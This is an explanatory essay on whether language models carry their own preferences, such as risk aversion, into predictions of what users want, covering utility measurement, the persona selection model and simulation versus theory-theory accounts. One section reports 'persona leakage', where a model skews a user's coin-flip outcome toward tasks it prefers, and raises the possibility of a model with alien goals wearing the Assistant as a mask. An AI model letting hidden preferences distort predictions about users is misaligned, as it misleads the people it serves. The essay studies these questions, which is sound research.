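# Whether AI models predicting people's preferences carry over their own, and when this causes bias

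## What it means for a model to carry its own preferences into a prediction

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them what somebody else would want, such as which product a customer would pick, how a population would answer a survey, or what a user would like done with her savings. The models also make choices of their own when a researcher asks them to, and those choices follow patterns. Researchers can test whether these patterns influence the predictions, but the question needs to be stated carefully.

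Suppose an assistant favours cautious investments, and a user who enjoys risk gives it money to invest but says little about herself. The assistant has to guess which of two funds she wants. One has an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns scatter) of 10%. The other has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%.

The caution in this example is realistic. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models choices of this form and found all of them risk averse. They scored each portfolio as its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and estimated the size of penalty that best explained each model's choices. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B had the largest penalty, nearly four times that of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which had the smallest. On those estimates, the Mistral model would lean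 toward the 5% fund above and the Alibaba model toward the 12% fund.

Suppose the assistant names the 5% fund. It may favour that fund itself, meaning that it picks the fund when no user is involved. It may predict that the user favours the fund, which is a claim about her and can be wrong. Or it may recommend the fund, and a recommendation can differ from both the assistant's own preference and its prediction. A sensible adviser may know that a client wants the volatile fund and still advise against it because the client has no other savings. An observer who sees only the advice therefore can't tell what the assistant predicted.

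A cautious model also doesn't always give cautious advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that models base their investment advice mainly on the risk tolerance users state, and give too little weight to age, income and the need for ready cash. A user who states her risk tolerance will therefore probably get advice that reflects it. The case is harder when she hasn't stated it, because the model then has to infer or assume one.

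A *disposition* is a model's stable tendency to favour some options over others, which researchers measure from the model's own choices. Calling it a disposition doesn't imply that the model has feelings. The *target* is the person or group whose preferences the model is predicting. *Projection* means letting one's own preference influence the prediction of the target's, whether or not that is justified. *Egocentric bias* means giving one's own preference more weight in that prediction than it deserves as evidence about the target.

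A model projects its own disposition onto a prediction only if the prediction would have been different had the disposition been different. This is much harder to observe than agreement between the two, which does not establish projection. For example, a cautious model may predict that a saver will be cautious simply because many savers are.

### Base models, post-training and the Assistant

Developers make an assistant in two stages. They first train a model to continue text from a very large collection, which produces a *base model*. It has no assigned role or fixed character, but its training has given it a great deal of practice at working out what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the example of a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job,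 not knowing that he is seeking the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda and David each want, and these wants are not its own.

A base model can serve as a rough assistant if it is given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" to continue. It writes the Assistant's next lines much as it would write David's. In *post-training*, the second stage, developers train the model on many such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The resulting *post-trained model* answers by default as a character called the *Assistant persona*. Nearly everyone who uses a commercial chatbot is talking to this character.

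### How researchers measure a disposition

A single question reveals little about what a model favours, because the answer can change with the wording or the order of the options. Researchers instead collect many pairwise choices and look for a scale that explains them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for many later studies. They described two states of the world, A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

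They then fitted a utility score to every option. In the model they used (a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone), the utility of an option $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $m_x$ with variance $s_x^2$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and larger gaps into probabilities nearer to 100%.

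To illustrate the fitting, suppose a researcher offers a model a savings account, an index fund and shares in a single start-up, and asks about each of the three pairs 100 times. The model chooses the savings account over the fund 69 times, the fund over the start-up 69 times, and the savings account over the start-up 84 times. If the variances are set so that the denominator equals 1, scores of 0.5 for the savings account, 0 for the fund and −0.5 for the start-up reproduce all three results, because a gap of 0.5 corresponds to 69% and a gap of 1 to 84%. Only the gaps between scores affect these percentages, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged.

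The 84% is also a small test of coherence. If the model had preferred the start-up to the savings account, its choices would have formed a cycle, and no set of scores could have fitted them. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer in larger models, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. The number of pairs grows quickly as options are added. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times took 102,960 queries to a single model.

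The scores seem more reliable for the order of a model's preferences than for their strength. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the models ranked portfolios consistently and almost never chose one that was worse on both return and risk. But when both portfolios in a pair were identical, many models chose almost entirely by position. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly models preferred one of those two over the other. This matters for any study that relates the strength of a disposition to the size of an error in prediction. Buchanan and Foster also made the models answer in a single token (a unit of text, here one letter) without reasoning first, and a model that deliberates might choose differently.

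Some evidence suggests that models' attitudes to risk are stable across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three different tasks: steering a drone, sorting hospital patients by urgency, and allocating investments. In each task they asked the model how risky the situation was before asking what to do, to distinguish models that perceive little danger from those that accept more of it. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Five models is a small number, but their behavior is roughly as stable as a preference must be to count as a disposition.

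A model's disposition to choose certain outcomes may not show up elsewhere in its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which models produced work for a competition, with a sponsor promising to fund some outcome if the work won. The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices between unseen pairs of outcomes with over 85% accuracy, but the study reports a gap between those utilities and the quality of the work. If a strong preference between outcomes need not make a model write a better entry, it can't be assumed to affect the model's predictions about people either.

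### Which self could carry over

When a language model predicts someone's preferences, at least three sets of preferences could count as its own and carry over into the prediction, whereas for a human predictor it is fairly clear whose preferences could carry over.

One possible source of these preferences is the range of characters that the model learned from text. A base model can continue the words of a gambler or a pension trustee, and there is no obvious reason to expect its predictions to favor the preferences of either. If anything carried over from this source, it would presumably be the preferences common among people who write, and the error would have little to do with the finished assistant's own choices.

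Another candidate is the Assistant persona. Most measurements of "the model's preferences" are in fact measurements of the Assistant, because researchers usually put their questions to a post-trained model in its default character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, are explicit about this. They had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, gave no persona instructions, and treated the resulting preferences as the Assistant's. When they told Google's Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character, its preferences changed so much that they correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's. (The same study identifies a "preference vector" inside the model that tracks such choices.)

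The remaining candidate is a role that the prompt assigns. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models from 2024 a standard questionnaire that banks use to assess clients' risk tolerance. They varied only the opening line, which told the model what sort of person to be.

| Average risk score | Individual investor (default) | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking |
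|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7 | 11.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 9.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.7 | 9.0 | 38.5 |

The role changed the scores much more than the choice of model did. GPT-4o and Llama differed by five points in the default condition and by half a point as risk-seekers. GPT-4o had the highest score in every column, which could mean that a model's default preference partly persists when it plays a role, but Llama went from last place to a close second as a risk-seeker. Three models are too few to settle the question. The "default" was also a role, since the prompt told the model to suppose it was an individual investor.

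The possible sources of error lead to different expectations about the risk-loving user. If the Assistant's own caution carries over into its predictions, they should be too cautious for all sorts of people, and retraining the Assistant to like risk should shift them. If the error comes from the spread of characters in the training text, that retraining should make little difference. If it comes from an assigned role, the error should change whenever the prompt changes.

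### The persona selection model and its doubts

Marks and colleagues use their persona selection model to explain how the candidates relate. On this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model still simulates characters after post-training, so the Assistant is something like a character in a story it writes, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves. Much of the evidence is that models seem to produce the Assistant's replies using the same internal representations they formed for characters in text.

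On this view, a fairly natural meaning of "the model's own preferences" is the Assistant's preferences. This makes it somewhat puzzling that they carry over into predictions about the user. A competent author can write a reckless character without being reckless, and a model that simulates people should similarly be able to predict a user's preferences without mixing in the Assistant's.

One of their experiments suggests that the separation is imperfect. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. In one version, heads meant a type of probability exercise the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied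 the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently gave the higher probability to the outcome it preferred. Its base model typically stayed near 50% for each side.

The Assistant's preferences appeared in that text even though the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation "persona leakage", meaning that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. They also suggest that the model itself may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, or that it may have learned to expect stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like. The experiment is only indirect evidence about projection, because it involved a coin, which has no preferences to predict. The unwelcome task in the example is also dangerous, so a general reluctance to write harmful text could account for part of the effect.

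The three researchers say they don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is an agent with alien goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character appears, in a way that serves an aim none of the characters has. The researchers think the evidence so far does little to decide between these views. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the shorter version for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less like characters. If there is a self behind the Assistant, measuring the Assistant's choices could miss the preferences that matter.

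### Three ways to arrive at a prediction

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to choose between lotteries while playing real survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, education and income. Both models chose more cautiously than the respondents had. The Assistant's own caution may have carried over into the roles, but comparing role-played answers with human ones can't show that, because a model with mistaken ideas about people in Dhaka could make the same error even if its own preferences played no part.

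Philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of how one mind predicts another, and each suggests a different source for such an error. On the *simulation* account, the predictor runs its own decision process on the target's supposed situation, beliefs and desires. On the *theory* account, it applies generalisations about how people think and act, and does not use its own preferences. On the *stereotype* account, it relies on beliefs about a group the target belongs to.

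People appear to mix these methods. In *Stereotypes and false consensus*, Roth and Voskort (2014) asked financial professionals and students to predict how much risk other people would take. The predictors used the target's demographics and self-described attitude to risk, but they also showed a considerable false consensus effect, the tendency of people who choose an option to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it.

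You can't tell from a correct answer which method produced it, because different methods can give the same answer. Suppose the assistant correctly guesses that its user wants the 12% fund. It may have imagined itself in her place, with the taste for risk it supposes she has. It may have applied the generalisation that people with a secure income tolerate losses. Or it may have noticed that she is 25 and works at a start-up, and relied on its beliefs about such people.

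## Predicting others by using one's own mind (the simulation view)

Philosophers developed the idea of simulation to explain how people predict one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), the modern view dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Alvin Goldman adopted the view in 1989 and defended it most fully in *Simulating Minds* (2006).

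Gordon proposed that a person predicts someone else with the same system that makes her own decisions. The system runs "partially disengaged from its 'natural' inputs and fed instead with suppositions and images", and the resulting decision serves as the prediction. Goldman described the everyday experience as "imagining ourselves in their shoes and determining what we would choose to do". Heal identified the assumption that makes this reasonable, which is that other people "are like me in being thinkers". Davies (1994) remarked that the friends of simulation "are united by what they oppose", and all three were arguing against the dominant view that people predict each other with a largely unconscious theory of how minds work.

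### How the procedure works

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, described the procedure in more detail than Gordon and Goldman had, before arguing against it. They compared the predictor to an engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. The engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory or test a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. Someone predicting another person can similarly use a theory or a model, and doesn't have to build the model because their own mind can serve as one.

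Normally, a person's beliefs and desires go into her decision-making system, which sends its decisions to the mechanisms that control her movements. To simulate a man in another room, she supposes that she has his beliefs and desires instead of her own. She then runs the system on these pretend inputs while it is disconnected from action, so that a decision to leave the building doesn't make her stand up, and attributes the decision to him. Stich and Nichols call this "off-line" simulation. She doesn't need to know how people reach decisions, and she may be aware only of the prediction itself.

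They wrote that the prediction will often be right if her decision-making system is similar to his and her pretend beliefs and desires are close to his real ones.

Goldman and Gordon disagree about how the simulation ends. Goldman thinks the predictor looks inward at the simulated state, recognises what kind of state it is, and judges that the other person has it. Gordon thinks the predictor can usually skip this. She imagines being the other person, much as an actor becomes a character, and so already represents his state of mind. Gordon also distinguishes imagining *oneself* in someone's situation from imagining *being that person* in it. A predictor who only imagines herself in the situation changes the circumstances but keeps her own tastes.

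### How a predictor's own preferences get in

Suppose Nadia wants to predict when her brother Omar will leave for the airport. He has to be there by nine, and the drive usually takes an hour but occasionally two. Nadia hates waiting at airports, so she would leave at eight. Omar is happy to sit there with a book, so he leaves at seven.

Nadia knows that Omar doesn't mind waiting, and she tries to suppose that she doesn't either. But some of her own dislike of waiting stays in the input, so she predicts eight. Simulationists call this a failure of *quarantine*, their word for keeping one's own beliefs and desires apart from the pretend ones.

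Suppose Nadia does set her dislike aside. Her prediction can still be wrong if she and Omar reach decisions differently. Perhaps she plans for the usual journey time and ignores unlikely delays, while he plans for the worst case. Even when she uses his beliefs and desires as inputs to her own decision-making system, she sees no reason to leave before eight, so she predicts eight again.

Nadia makes the same prediction either way, and it matches what she would do herself. Reminding her how relaxed Omar is about waiting could help find the cause, because the reminder might correct a faulty input but wouldn't change the way she decides.

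Nadia may also not know how Omar feels about airports. Gordon and Goldman both expected a predictor to fall back on herself in such cases. Under Gordon's "principle of least pretending", she departs from her own view of the world only when something about the other person requires it. Goldman thought people assume others share their basic likings, such as for food or warmth, until they learn otherwise. Projection is therefore the default in simulation and not necessarily a malfunction. If the assistant in the earlier example simulates a client who has said nothing about risk, its own caution will stay in the input, which may or may not be egocentric bias.

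### The case for simulation

Much of the appeal of simulation is that it reuses the decision-making system people already need in order to act. Gordon argued that if this system can also run on pretend inputs, a separate store of generalisations about how people think would merely duplicate it.

Stich and Nichols replied that simulation loses its advantage in simplicity when one counts everything a predictor needs. A simulator doesn't have to store information about how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision-making system. But she needs extra machinery to disconnect that system, feed it pretend inputs and interpret the output. A predictor with a theory has to store the theory, but she can probably apply it with the machinery she already uses to predict how physical objects behave. They concluded that the argument can't help either side much until someone has working versions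 of both systems to compare.

Brain scans give simulation more direct support. If people simulate, they should think about another person's mind using some of the processes they use to think about themselves. They should do this mainly when the other person seems similar to them, since only then is their own mind a good model. Mitchell, Banaji and Macrae tested both predictions in *The Link between Social Cognition and Self-referential Thought* (2005).

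They scanned 18 people while each looked at 240 photographs of faces, for three seconds apiece. A cue before each face told the participant to judge either how pleased the person seemed about being photographed or how symmetrical the face was. Only the first judgment requires a guess about the person's state of mind. The researchers first mentioned similarity about half an hour after the scan, when they had the participants look at the faces again and rate how similar each person was to themselves.

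In the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, activity rose with the other person's similarity to the participant when participants had judged pleasure, but not when they had judged symmetry. The peak of this effect lay close to the peaks from seven earlier studies, in which people had described their own personalities, reported their feelings or taken a first-person perspective. A region higher up responded more strongly to the pleasure question in general, but its activity tended to be slightly higher for dissimilar people. Mitchell and colleagues speculated that this upper region supports a more general method that people can use when simulation is inappropriate.

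The result fits simulation but doesn't establish it. The participants didn't report thinking about themselves; Mitchell and colleagues inferred that they did from what the region does in other tasks. They also acknowledged that their data can't rule out a version of the theory view in which people use facts about themselves as premises, and rely on those facts more for people who seem similar. They didn't test whether participants who dislike being photographed judged other people to be less pleased, a pattern that would have been evidence of projection.

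### The objection from mistaken predictions

Egocentric errors seem at first to favour simulation. Gordon pointed to an experiment in which a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. His mother then moves the chocolate to a cupboard. Five-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the box, but three- to four-year-olds say he will look in the cupboard, where they know it is. Gordon took this as the kind of error an immature simulator would make.

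Stich and Nichols replied that a child with an incomplete theory of mind would make the same egocentric error. She might have learned how beliefs and desires lead to action while still assuming that everyone's beliefs match the facts. An egocentric error therefore doesn't show whether a child or a language model was using simulation or a theory.

Stich and Nichols's main objection to the simulation view is that people fail to predict quirks of human behaviour they don't know about. If a predictor runs her own decision-making system on the right inputs, her predictions should reflect these quirks even if she has never heard of them, because her own system has them too. A predictor who relies on a theory will miss whatever the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols concluded that false beliefs about human psychology must be guiding people's predictions.

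In one experiment they cite, the seller of one-dollar lottery tickets handed some buyers a ticket and let others pick their own, then later tried to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had been given no choice asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had picked asked for $8.67. Stich described the set-up to large undergraduate classes on several occasions, and almost nobody predicted the difference. In another experiment, shoppers judged the quality of a row of garments that were in fact identical and strongly preferred those on the right, which few people expect to do when they imagine themselves in the shop.

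Simulationists reply that the error comes from the inputs. A student in a lecture hall hasn't stood in front of the seller, looked over several tickets and picked one. If she fails to imagine whatever about choosing a ticket makes it feel valuable, her decision-making system will produce the wrong price even though it works exactly as the buyers' systems did.

This is plausible for the lottery, but the same reply could explain away almost any mistake unless someone can say beforehand which inputs are missing. It is also hard to apply to another experiment that Stich and Nichols discuss. A child and a companion both see that a container holds only chocolate nuts, and an experimenter tells the companion that she has moved one of them into a bag. Four-year-olds can work out what is in the bag when they are in the companion's position, but a substantial majority said that the companion didn't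 know, because the companion hadn't seen the transfer. These children seem to have all the inputs they need, and they make the inference themselves, but they don't expect someone else to make it.

Simulation should pull the children's predictions toward their own response, but their error moves them away from it. Language models can be tested the same way. If a model makes one choice when a prompt gives it certain beliefs and desires, but predicts a different choice for a person with the same beliefs and desires, simulation probably doesn't explain the prediction.

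### What a model's own decision process could be

On the simulation view, a person predicts others' decisions with the same system she uses to make her own. It is much less clear what system a language model would use to do this.

Some philosophers define simulation as the reuse of a mental mechanism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, picturing a banana reuses the visual system, whose primary function is seeing. On this view, people may predict others by reusing the mechanism they use to make their own decisions. A language model may do the reverse, because the base model's primary function is already to predict what all sorts of people will say and choose, and the Assistant's own choices come later. When the model decides as the Assistant, it may be reusing its mechanism for predicting others.

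The simulation view requires that some part of the network both determines what the Assistant prefers and operates when the model predicts what a user prefers. Using the same network for both tasks isn't enough, since that network also does unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found is a candidate for this shared part, if it also influences predictions about other people.

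Heal raised the possibility that a mind contains two separate mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real decisions and one for imagined ones. She thought a definition of simulation shouldn't depend on whether there are two mechanisms or one, but the difference matters a lot for projection. A model might have one component for making the Assistant's choices and another for predicting users' choices, and the two might happen to treat risk in the same way. The model's predictions would then resemble the Assistant's preferences, but retraining the Assistant to take more risks wouldn't necessarily change those predictions.

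Researchers have also used the idea of simulation to improve models' answers. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed a two-stage prompt around perspective-taking. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) uses a simpler method, starting the model's answer with a phrase like its title. Better answers from such prompts wouldn't show that a model uses its own preferences, because the wording may just direct it to what the other person knows.

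### A test inside two models

In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) looked for simulation in the activations of two post-trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, and both models have 80 layers.

The test used short stories about false beliefs. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The model has to say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. In a matching true-belief story, Noor sees the swap. Llama answered 198 of the 200 false-belief questions correctly and Qwen 196. For each model, Aoki and Kawahara kept only the stories it answered correctly, fitted their method on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 40 or so.

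To model perspective-taking, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each story with "you" in place of Noor and answers that began "I believe". They also removed whatever the character didn't know. In the rewritten false-belief story, the coworker never appears, and you fill a pitcher with oat milk. In the rewritten true-belief story, you watch the swap.

They reasoned that if a model simulates Noor, its activations for the story about her should contain the activations it would have in her place. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and fitted a matrix $W$ that converts those for the original story, $x$, into those for the "you" version, $y$, as accurately as possible. A good fit would show only a correlation, so they also changed the activations and watched what happened to the answers. For each test story they computed the new activations $\tilde{x}$ that minimise

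$$\lVert W\tilde{x}-\tilde{y}\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{y}$ comes from the version in which you watch the swap. The left-hand term pushes the model toward the state it would be in if it had seen the swap itself. The right-hand term keeps the activations near their original values, and does so more strongly when $\alpha$ is large. If the model uses the simulated perspective to answer, this change should flip its answer about Noor from oat milk to almond milk.

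As a control, they repeated the procedure with $y$, taken from the version without a swap, which should not change the answer. They measured success by the net effect, which is the share of answers that flipped under the intervention minus the share that flipped under the control. It would equal 1 if the intervention flipped every answer and the control flipped none.

The largest net effect was 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, both at layer 75, a difference of eight or nine answers across about 40 test stories. In both models, the effect was at or near zero in early layers and appeared mostly in later ones. It also depended on $\alpha$. Very small values disrupted Llama so badly that it stopped choosing either option, and large values changed nothing. Aoki and Kawahara tried 16 layers and 11 values of $\alpha$. Each maximum is therefore the best of 176 results, most of them close to zero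 and some negative, so the effect might well be smaller on new stories.

Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation "may partially explain" how these models reason about other minds. They are cautious because the effects fall far short of 1, and because the models may also rely on heuristics. They assumed a linear map between the two perspectives, so they would have missed a more complicated relation.

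Even a large effect could have another explanation, because the activations for the version in which you watch the swap presumably encode the answer, almond milk, as well as anything specific to the first-person view. A model that applied a rule such as "people believe what they have seen" would also represent that answer, and pushing its activations toward almond milk might flip its response just as well. Aoki and Kawahara averaged the activations over both orders of the answer options, which removes information about the letters a and b but not about the type of milk.

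The rewritten stories also probably don't capture the model's own perspective. Telling a chatbot that it works in a coffee shop is in effect asking the Assistant to play a second character. The stories are also only about beliefs. The model doesn't have to predict whether Noor likes oat milk, and its own preferences have no bearing on the answer. A test of projection would need a choice on which the model and the target differ, such as the one between the two funds.

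## Predicting others from learned generalisations (the theory view)

Nadia could also predict when her brother will leave for the airport without imagining herself in his place. She knows that travellers want to catch their flights, that people who don't mind waiting tend to leave early, and that Omar doesn't mind waiting. She can infer from these facts that he will leave at seven, and her own dislike of airports doesn't affect the inference.

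According to the *theory-theory*, people usually predict each other using learned generalisations that connect situations to beliefs and desires, and beliefs and desires to actions. For example, people tend to believe what they have seen, and to do what they think will get them what they want. Most people couldn't list these generalisations, just as most speakers of a language couldn't state its grammar. The view gets its name from being a theory about people having a theory. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman are among its best-known defenders.

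Some theory-theorists, including Gopnik (1996), add that children acquire the theory much as scientists acquire theirs. *Theory Theory To The Max*, a critical review, quotes her claim that scientists and children use "the same particularly powerful and flexible set of cognitive devices". On this account, a three-year-old who expects Maxi to look for his chocolate in the cupboard is relying on an early version of the theory, which she revises after seeing enough people look in the wrong place.

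A language model could predict people from generalisations even if it learned them very differently from a child. Its mistakes would then come from errors in those generalisations rather than from projecting its own preferences. For example, if two predictors rely on a theory that wrongly implies young people love risk, they will make the same mistake about a young client, even if one is cautious and the other is a gambler.

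### Working back from an action to a preference

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the theory view a mathematical form. Planning starts from a goal and a situation and works out what to do. An observer has the opposite problem, because she sees what someone does and has to work out what that person wants. Baker and colleagues proposed that observers solve it by running a model of planning in reverse, using Bayes' rule. For a preference and a single action in a known situation, the rule is

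$$P(\text{preference}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{preference})\times P(\text{preference})$$

The last term, the *prior*, is how common the observer thinks the preference is before she sees the action. The middle term is how likely someone with that preference is to act this way. Multiplying the two terms for each possible preference, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each preference given the action.

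Baker and colleagues assumed that people usually choose the option that serves their goal best, but not always. If someone values one of two options more than the other by an amount $d$, the probability that she picks it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she follows her preferences. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks the option she values more.

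Suppose the client has told her assistant nothing about her attitude to risk, but it learns that she once put her savings into a volatile technology fund instead of a bond fund. The assistant has learned that about 30% of savers like risk and 70% prefer safety, and it considers which type she is. If each type values its favourite fund $d=1$ more than the other, and $\beta$ is 1.4, then 80% of risk-lovers and 20% of safety-lovers would have bought the technology fund.

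| | Prior | Chance of buying the technology fund | Product | Probability after the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes risk | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Prefers safety | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The assistant must now predict whether she wants the fund with the 12% return or the one with the 5% return. If the same 80% and 20% apply to this choice, the probability that she wants the 12% fund is 0.63 × 0.80 + 0.37 × 0.20, or about 58%. Her purchase raised the probability that she likes risk from 30% to 63%. With $\beta$ at 4, it would have risen to about 96%. With $\beta$ at 0, it would have stayed at 30%, because she would have been choosing at random and her purchase would be no evidence of her preferences.

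This calculation doesn't use the assistant's own preference. An assistant that would pick the 5% fund for itself and one that would pick the 12% fund should both arrive at 58% if they start from the same numbers.

A prediction is theory-based in the sense used here only if the predictor gets its numbers from what it has learned about people in general. This condition matters a lot because Bayes' rule can be applied to numbers from any source. A cautious assistant might assume that 90% of savers are like itself. Given the same purchase, it would then calculate only a 31% chance that the client likes risk and a 38% chance that she wants the 12% fund. It would have applied Bayes' rule correctly but still projected its own caution onto the client through the prior.

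Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow the formula. Volunteers watched animated dots, which the instructions described as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, the volunteers rated it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

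In another experiment, 23 people watched an alien's past journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. A version of the formula that allowed for an errand on the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96. Without errands, the correlation was about zero. The formula therefore needed a set of possible goals similar to the one people consider, as well as correct arithmetic. Similarly, an assistant can't infer from a client's behaviour that she enjoys risk if it never considers that possibility.

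### What a model could learn from other people's records

Language models seem well placed to predict people from learned generalisations. A child knows a limited number of people and can always use her own mind as an example. A base model learns from the writing of an enormous number of people, including reviews, diaries, arguments and survey reports. Much of this learning happens before post-training gives the model an Assistant character with its own preferences. When a user asks what someone else would want, the model could in principle apply what it has learned and ignore the Assistant's preferences.

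Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave models a task that requires this kind of knowledge. They used a survey in which almost 130,000 people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated what share of others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were.

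The models had to estimate what people in each country *believed* about each other. In Argentina, for example, 62% of people were willing to contribute, but people thought that about 38% were. A model that estimated Argentinians' willingness correctly but treated their beliefs about each other as accurate would have answered 62%.

Powdthavee and Geiger varied how much they told the models about each country. Each error below is the average distance, in percentage points, between a model's estimates and the survey results. The last column gives the correlation between the model's estimate of the gap between actual and perceived willingness and the real gap, when the prompt also included facts about age, education, income and climate.

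| | Error, country name only | Error, name and actual willingness | Correlation with the real gaps, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 0.15 |

The claim in the title fits Claude and Llama much better than the other two models. Given all the facts, Claude had an error of about 5 points, roughly the same as ordinary regressions fitted to the survey data. GPT-4o mini and Gemini predicted less accurately when given the number of people who were actually willing. Their predictions tied people's perceptions too closely to reality, which fits other evidence that models overestimate how rational people are.

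The models might have memorised the survey results, which came out in early 2024. Powdthavee and Geiger can't fully exclude this, but they give reasons to doubt it. Swapping the names of rich and poor countries while keeping the other facts the same barely changed the errors, whereas a model recalling the results should have based its estimates on the names. Reversing the figures for actual willingness made the estimates of Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini significantly worse, so these models were using the figures. Claude's estimates also got slightly worse, but that could have been chance. GPT-4o mini's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, before the results were public, yet its error when given only country names was just slightly larger than Claude's.

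Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the better models capture *social projection*, people's tendency to judge others by themselves. In countries where more people were willing to contribute, people also thought that more of their compatriots were willing. Claude's estimates rose with actual willingness at almost exactly the same rate as people's estimates did. National averages are weak evidence of projection, though, because people in a country with many willing contributors may simply have noticed some of them.

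Even so, the study illustrates how a model could know that people project without projecting itself. Suppose a model has learned, as part of its theory of people, that their guesses about others' willingness rise with their own willingness but fall well short of the true figure. If it reads that 62% of Argentinians are willing to give up income to fight climate change, it can estimate that they believe the figure is about 38%. It could do this whether or not the Assistant would give up any income.

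Accurate predictions don't prove that a model's own views had no influence. To check that, a researcher would have to compare models that take opposite views of climate action but have learned the same things about people. All four models were also less accurate for poorer countries and for those where fewer people use the internet. The theory view predicts this, since there are fewer records to learn from. If models ever substitute their own preferences for missing information, they would be most likely to do so for these countries.

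### One theory or many separate habits

A large collection of accurate generalisations may still fall short of a theory. In Gopnik's sense, a theory is a unified set of principles for both predicting and explaining actions. In November 2024, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had such a theory (*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, 2026).

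Muchovej and colleagues first described a man called Jason in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The prompt gave the real contents, what Jason believed they were, and which fruits he liked, and GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule that combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. The test was fairly easy, since this rule gives "box" as the answer 85% of the time, but a rule that always gave "box" matched GPT-4o's answers less well.

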